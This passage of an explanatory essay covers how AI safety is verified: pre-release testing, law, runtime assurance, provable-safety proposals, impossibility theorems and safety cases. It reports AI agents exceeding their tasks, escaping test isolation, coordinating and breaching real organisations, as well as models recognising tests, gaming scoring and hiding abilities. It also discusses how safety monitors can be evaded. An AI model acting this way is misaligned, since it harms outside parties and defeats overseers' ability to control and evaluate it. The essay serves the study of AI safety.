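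The AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, but its findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first customers got the model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the released version would behave like this. They do show that a newer model can be worse than an older one at staying within its instructions, and customers might have wanted to know that at release.

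Evaluators have also acknowledged limits to what they can measure. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it could not tell how far above that the model's horizon might be.

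The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that results from tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from actual use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

More time would help with some of this, but a general-purpose model also lacks the kind of specification that EASA starts from. EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant which task a system supports, where its limits are and what people should not use it for. A chatbot's developer can list forbidden uses but not every permitted one, because customers keep inventing new uses. Each new use may have its own standard, and nobody checks whether the pre-release tests met it.

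### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

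A test environment is ordinary software, and its specification is simple to state: nothing inside may affect anything outside. Nobody had shown that these environments met it. People outside the laboratories therefore bore some of the risk before the developers had finished testing, which means verification can fall behind even before release. Aviation regulators treat a test flight as a hazard itself and require special permission for it.

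The incidents also cast doubt on test results. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. An agent that works this out may score high without having the ability being tested, or may hide an ability it has. Isolating agents from one another also matters, because agents that share information are not independent trials, so the rule of three does not apply to them.

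### What the law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Their makers must also guard against adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An amendment postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

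The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under the amended Act, companies can keep using these systems in the meantime. Aviation's standard, ED-324, is also late, and EASA says its first proposal responds to the same chapter of the Act. But until aviation has an agreed standard, an applicant has to negotiate the evidence case by case before anyone flies with the system.

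The Act sets different duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 it has required their developers to evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks, but it does not require approval before release. In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

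### Evidence that developers do hold back

Developers sometimes cancel a release after testing. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is the best evidence that testing can prevent a release. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released another model with similar results.

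OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. These decisions slowed the companies in a close race, but they followed incidents in which safeguards had failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. That made sense after tests had reached real organisations, but it temporarily reduced the supply of evidence that releases are supposed to be based on.

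A more general objection is that ordinary software also ships without proof. Nobody had to show that PHP was free of serious flaws before millions of websites adopted it. If a language model only drafts letters, its developer has shown about as much as most software companies do, and by the definition above there is no lag. The objection fails for uses held to a higher standard, such as medicine or payments. It also fails where the developer itself has identified a danger, because the developer must then show convincingly that its safeguards work.

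### Is the lag growing?

How far deployment runs ahead of verification depends on the measure. For driverless taxis the gap is shrinking, because every month of service adds to the miles driven. In cockpits it has stayed near zero, while the forecast dates for the first approvals have slipped. Measured by formal proof, the gap is enormous and shows no clear sign of closing, since even the best verifiers fail on many inputs to small transformers. In law, the AI Act's robustness duties have been postponed by 12 to 16 months.

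Tests of language models fell further behind the models' abilities in 2026. In January METR could still estimate a time horizon for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. By May the newest model was at the 16-hour limit of METR's scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, adding tasks of up to 64 hours would gain evaluators only eight months, and skilled people would first have to spend more than a working week on each of the longest tasks to establish how hard it is.

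## Can a system with a learned part be proved safe?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe without proving anything about the network inside it. They surround the network with simpler components that block dangerous actions, and prove that those components work. This suits aircraft, cars and robots, as long as somebody can state which situations are dangerous and how quickly the machine can get out of them. Some researchers want to extend the approach to all powerful AI, but nobody has a model of human behaviour precise enough to prove that a chatbot's advice is harmless. The theorems that others cite to argue that such proofs are impossible rule out only a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program.

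### Overruling the network

Runtime assurance means checking a system's actions while it runs and replacing the unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that this approach divides control between a primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, and a backup controller that only has to keep the system safe. A monitor watches both the system and the primary controller's commands, and switches to the backup while there is still time to recover. The best-known version is called Simplex.

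In May 2016 a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would need none about the workings of a neural network flying the aircraft. Airliners also use runtime assurance. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex, highly optimised controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

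### Two aircraft, 30 metres apart

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of the lead aircraft. A gap of 31 metres may already be too small, because the wingman may be closing too fast to avoid breaking the limit. In a simplified version, the wingman flies directly behind the leader and can only slow down. Let d be the gap in metres, v the closing speed in metres per second, and a the rate at which the wingman can reduce that speed. Ending the approach uses up a distance of v²/(2a), so the wingman is safe if

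d ≥ 30 + v²/(2a)

With a = 2, a closing speed of 10 requires a gap of 55 metres, and a closing speed of 20 requires 130.

Suppose a network flies the wingman and proposes an acceleration ten times a second. The monitor calculates where each proposal would put the aircraft a tenth of a second later. If the gap is 56 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the gap would shrink to 54.99 metres. The closing speed would rise to 10.2 metres per second, which requires a gap of 56.01 metres. The monitor therefore rejects the command and the backup controller brakes. That leaves a gap of 55.01 metres and a closing speed of 9.8 metres per second, which requires only 54.01 metres.

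The proof begins with the aircraft in a safe state. The monitor only lets through commands that lead to another safe state. Braking also leads from one safe state to another, because for each metre the gap shrinks, the wingman needs one metre less to stop closing in. The gap therefore never falls below 30 metres, whatever the network proposes. Since the proof doesn't depend on the network, engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, whereas testing strictly has to start again with each new set of weights.

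### What has to be known

The proof assumes that the leader holds its speed, that the wingman really can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and that the monitor knows the gap and the closing speed exactly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. The usual remedy is to assume the worst within some range, and this takes up space:

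| Assumption | Gap needed at a closing speed of 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| Leader holds its speed, sensors are exact | 55 m |
| Sensors may overstate the gap by 5 m and understate the closing speed by 1 m/s | 65 m |
| Leader may slow down at up to 1 m/s² | 80 m |
| Leader may slow down as hard as the wingman | no gap is large enough |

In the last case, the backup controller needs another way to avoid danger, such as turning away. As the engineers allow for more possibilities, the monitor intervenes more often, until the network is rarely in control.

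The backup controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop, but an aeroplane may have to fly in circles. Safety limits can also conflict, such as when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by entering forbidden airspace. The backup doesn't have to work every time, or even be verified, if the monitor checks and stores a complete escape manoeuvre before each step. When the backup fails to find a new manoeuvre, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

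The hardest assumption to justify is that the monitor has the correct position of every object. A car has to detect pedestrians with its own sensors, usually by running a neural network on camera images. If the network misses someone, the monitor will not block a path that hits them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception by having a learned component and a safety component work together. It favours different algorithms or sensors over identical copies, which tend to make the same mistakes. This should make a missed pedestrian less likely, but any guarantee then depends on how often both components miss the same person, which engineers can only estimate from tests.

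*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that rely on large general-purpose models. The fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the model's job. For a chatbot, the fallback would be trivial, since the chatbot can always decline to answer. But the monitor is missing, because nobody has a formula for harmful advice like the one for the gap.

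### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It would rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, each of which can be weak or strong:

| Component | In the aircraft example | A weak version | A strong version |
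|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how the system's actions affect its surroundings | the equations for the gap and the closing speed | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a model proved to be faithful to the laws of physics |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | the gap is never below 30 metres | the intuitions of human judges | comprehensive rules in a formal language |
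| Verifier: what shows that the system complies | the proof and the monitor's checks | improvised tests | a proof short enough for people to follow |

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The verifier may also check each output rather than the network that produced it, so nobody has to understand the network.

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from tasks that are feasible now or soon to ones that nobody has achieved. When an AI translates a program from C into another language, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a household robot, the specification includes not harming people, which is much harder to express in a formal language. They point out that a rule for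 a whole system can be easier to state than rules for its parts. "Do not hit anyone" is a clearer requirement for a car than "recognise every pedestrian" is for its vision network, though the proof must still account for pedestrians the network misses.

Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, when the paper appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has funded researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. Such a language would make models easier to write and audit, but using it would not prove that they are accurate.

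Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already gone further, calling proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would eventually surpass the best humans in every field. In their proposal, computers would run only proof-carrying code, and the hardware would first check the proof that comes with it. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and proofs, but most of the finished programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Physical machines, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, would also need a proof of safety before they could operate.

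Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even the most intelligent machine cannot prove a falsehood, that checking a proof takes little computation, and that hostile AGIs will very likely find any weakness that no proof has ruled out. The first point holds for logic, but the software that checks proofs can be wrong, as when Lean accepted a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their claim that proof is the "only path" is also close to true by definition, because only a proof can supply what they mean by a guarantee. People accept many safeguards without such a guarantee, including nearly all the software in airliners.

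### Does the problem only move?

The obvious objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, while the physical world has no complete set of rules to reason from. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects in the human body. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and measuring its initial state would be as hard as simulating its behaviour. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that proving DNA sequences harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He maintains a widely used library for testing programs and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates claim too much.

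This objection does not rule out a narrower proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A stricter machine would refuse every sequence not on a list approved by biologists. Comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary programming task, so engineers could prove that the software does it correctly. The proof would not show that the list is right, and anyone who wanted a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

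To the general objection, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the system stays safe in the model for n steps. The system will then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is only 96.5%. To match the rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10¹⁴. The formula is correct, but using it requires establishing ε, and no feasible test could confirm a value that small.

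This supports Hatfield-Dodds's main criticism, that a world model doesn't solve the problem of showing that an AI is safe, because the developers must then show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

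The move helps if the new problem is easier than the old one. Engineers can measure how hard an aircraft brakes, but they cannot list everything a network with a million weights might do, so the move is clearly worthwhile for the two aircraft. It seems to make matters worse for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that defining harmful advice robustly would require a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on many facts about the reader's situation. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system finds ways to do harm without breaking the rule.

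They propose to handle human behaviour by modelling a set of possible reactions and proving safety for all of them. This works when the set is narrow. A car's designers can assume that no pedestrian runs faster than the world sprint record. What readers may do with a piece of advice has no comparable limit, and if the model allows every reaction, the proof will fail, just as it fails for the wingman when the leader can brake equally hard.

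Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a proof must cover everything the system might do. The knowledge needed for an attack may therefore be far too incomplete for a proof.

Neither Simplex nor Guaranteed Safe AI requires a proof about a model's weights, so some of Hatfield-Dodds's other criticisms don't apply to them. He points out that a language model has far too many weights for verifiers to handle and that proofs about real numbers ignore rounding. He also doubts that explicitly written software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. That is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan depends on replacing most deployed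 networks with code that computers can verify.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

A theorem that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953 seems to undermine all of these proposals. It shows that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word ATTACK. Given any program P and any input, one can write a new program that runs P on that input without printing anything and then prints ATTACK. The new program prints ATTACK exactly when P eventually stops. A checker that worked for every program could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

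The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs. If a program's only instruction is to print "hello", anyone can prove that it never prints ATTACK. For harder programs, programmers can use an incomplete checker, which sometimes gives no answer, or supply the proof themselves, as the seL4 team did.

Engineers can also add a filter that cuts off a program's output before it completes the forbidden word ATTACK. The combined program provably never prints the word, even if nobody can decide whether the original program would have. Runtime assurance uses the same approach, so engineers don't have to determine which networks are safe if they can build a system that is safe with any network in it.

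### Two claims of impossibility

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

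In the simplest version of the proof, a system A examines programs and reports whether they always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G stops, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can never answer that G stops, because that would make the answer false. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

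The theorem shows that a safe and trusted system must leave at least one solvable problem unsolved. The problem in the proof is about A itself, and a different system that could rely on A's safety might well solve it. The theorem does not rule out proving A safe. It assumes that A is safe, and people could base that assumption on a proof. For example, a system that always answers "don't know" is useless but provably safe in this sense.

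Panigrahy and Sharan's definition also omits most of what people usually mean by safety. For example, correct instructions for making a nerve agent would not violate it, because they contain no false claim. They acknowledge this limitation, and say that looser definitions of safety, trust and AGI may be compatible with each other and still useful.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues for the much broader conclusion that no system can be both genuinely general and persistently certifiable as safe. The preprint defines safety as any property of the function a program computes, as long as some functions have the property and others don't. Under that definition, Rice's theorem directly implies that no algorithm can decide safety for every program.

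But a developer needs a proof about only one system, not a procedure that works for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any single, fixed, finite system, though in the worst case it would take impossibly long. Verifying neural networks has the same worst-case problem, because it is NP-complete, yet verifiers still succeed on many networks.

He replies that an AGI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can determine for every system whether the next version will still be safe. This is again a claim about all systems. A developer could permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system would then have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real limitation, but a system that accepts it can still be proved safe.

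The rest of the conclusion depends on how he defines "general". He counts a system whose behaviour stops changing as narrow, and he accepts that narrow systems can be certified to remain safe. A language model with fixed weights would therefore be narrow, however many subjects it can discuss.

Another of his theorems states that any bounded verification scheme can be fooled if it accepts every system whose observed behaviour is correct. The theorem assumes that the verifier examines only a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so it is about testing. A proof can also use the code. For example, the two-step proof for the repaired list function covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of length and index without running the function.

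Rice's theorem rules out a method that always gives the right verdict on any AI system from any developer. This is a good reason to make developers supply the evidence, since they can design their systems to be checkable.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to make this case with numbers, which may come from theory, experiments or both. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should need a safety case to continue frontier training runs. Such a rule would apply before release, and AI agents had already broken out of test environments at that stage that summer.

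The main claim for a training run might be that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the developer's computers. Our breakdown of that claim shows how little of it a proof could cover:

| What the developer has to show | Best available support |
|---|---|
| The isolation software lets nothing out except through approved channels | Proof, if its core is small and built to be verified |
| The hardware, the settings and the staff's conduct match the proof's assumptions | Inspection and tests |
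| Monitors notice attempts to misuse the approved channels | Tests, including adaptive attacks |
| The model is not capable enough to defeat these measures | Tests, though the model may recognise them |
| Nobody has overlooked an important danger | Judgement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement, preferably not the developer's alone |

If the argument needs each of the first five claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is a 77% chance that all five are true. Proving the first one beyond doubt raises this only to 81%. A developer who has spent years on a verified kernel may therefore gain more from another month of looking for overlooked dangers than from further work on the kernel.

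Safeguards can also back each other up, so that harm occurs only if several fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both will fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent monitors that each miss one attack in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000. But monitors that are themselves learned may miss the same attacks, and an attacker who has found a way past one can adapt the attack until it gets past both. The developer would also have to test whether the monitors fail independently.

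For the two aircraft, proof could support much more of the case. The specification is one number, the fallback is simple, and engineers can measure the braking rate and the sensor errors on the real aircraft. They would still have to judge whether 30 metres is far enough.
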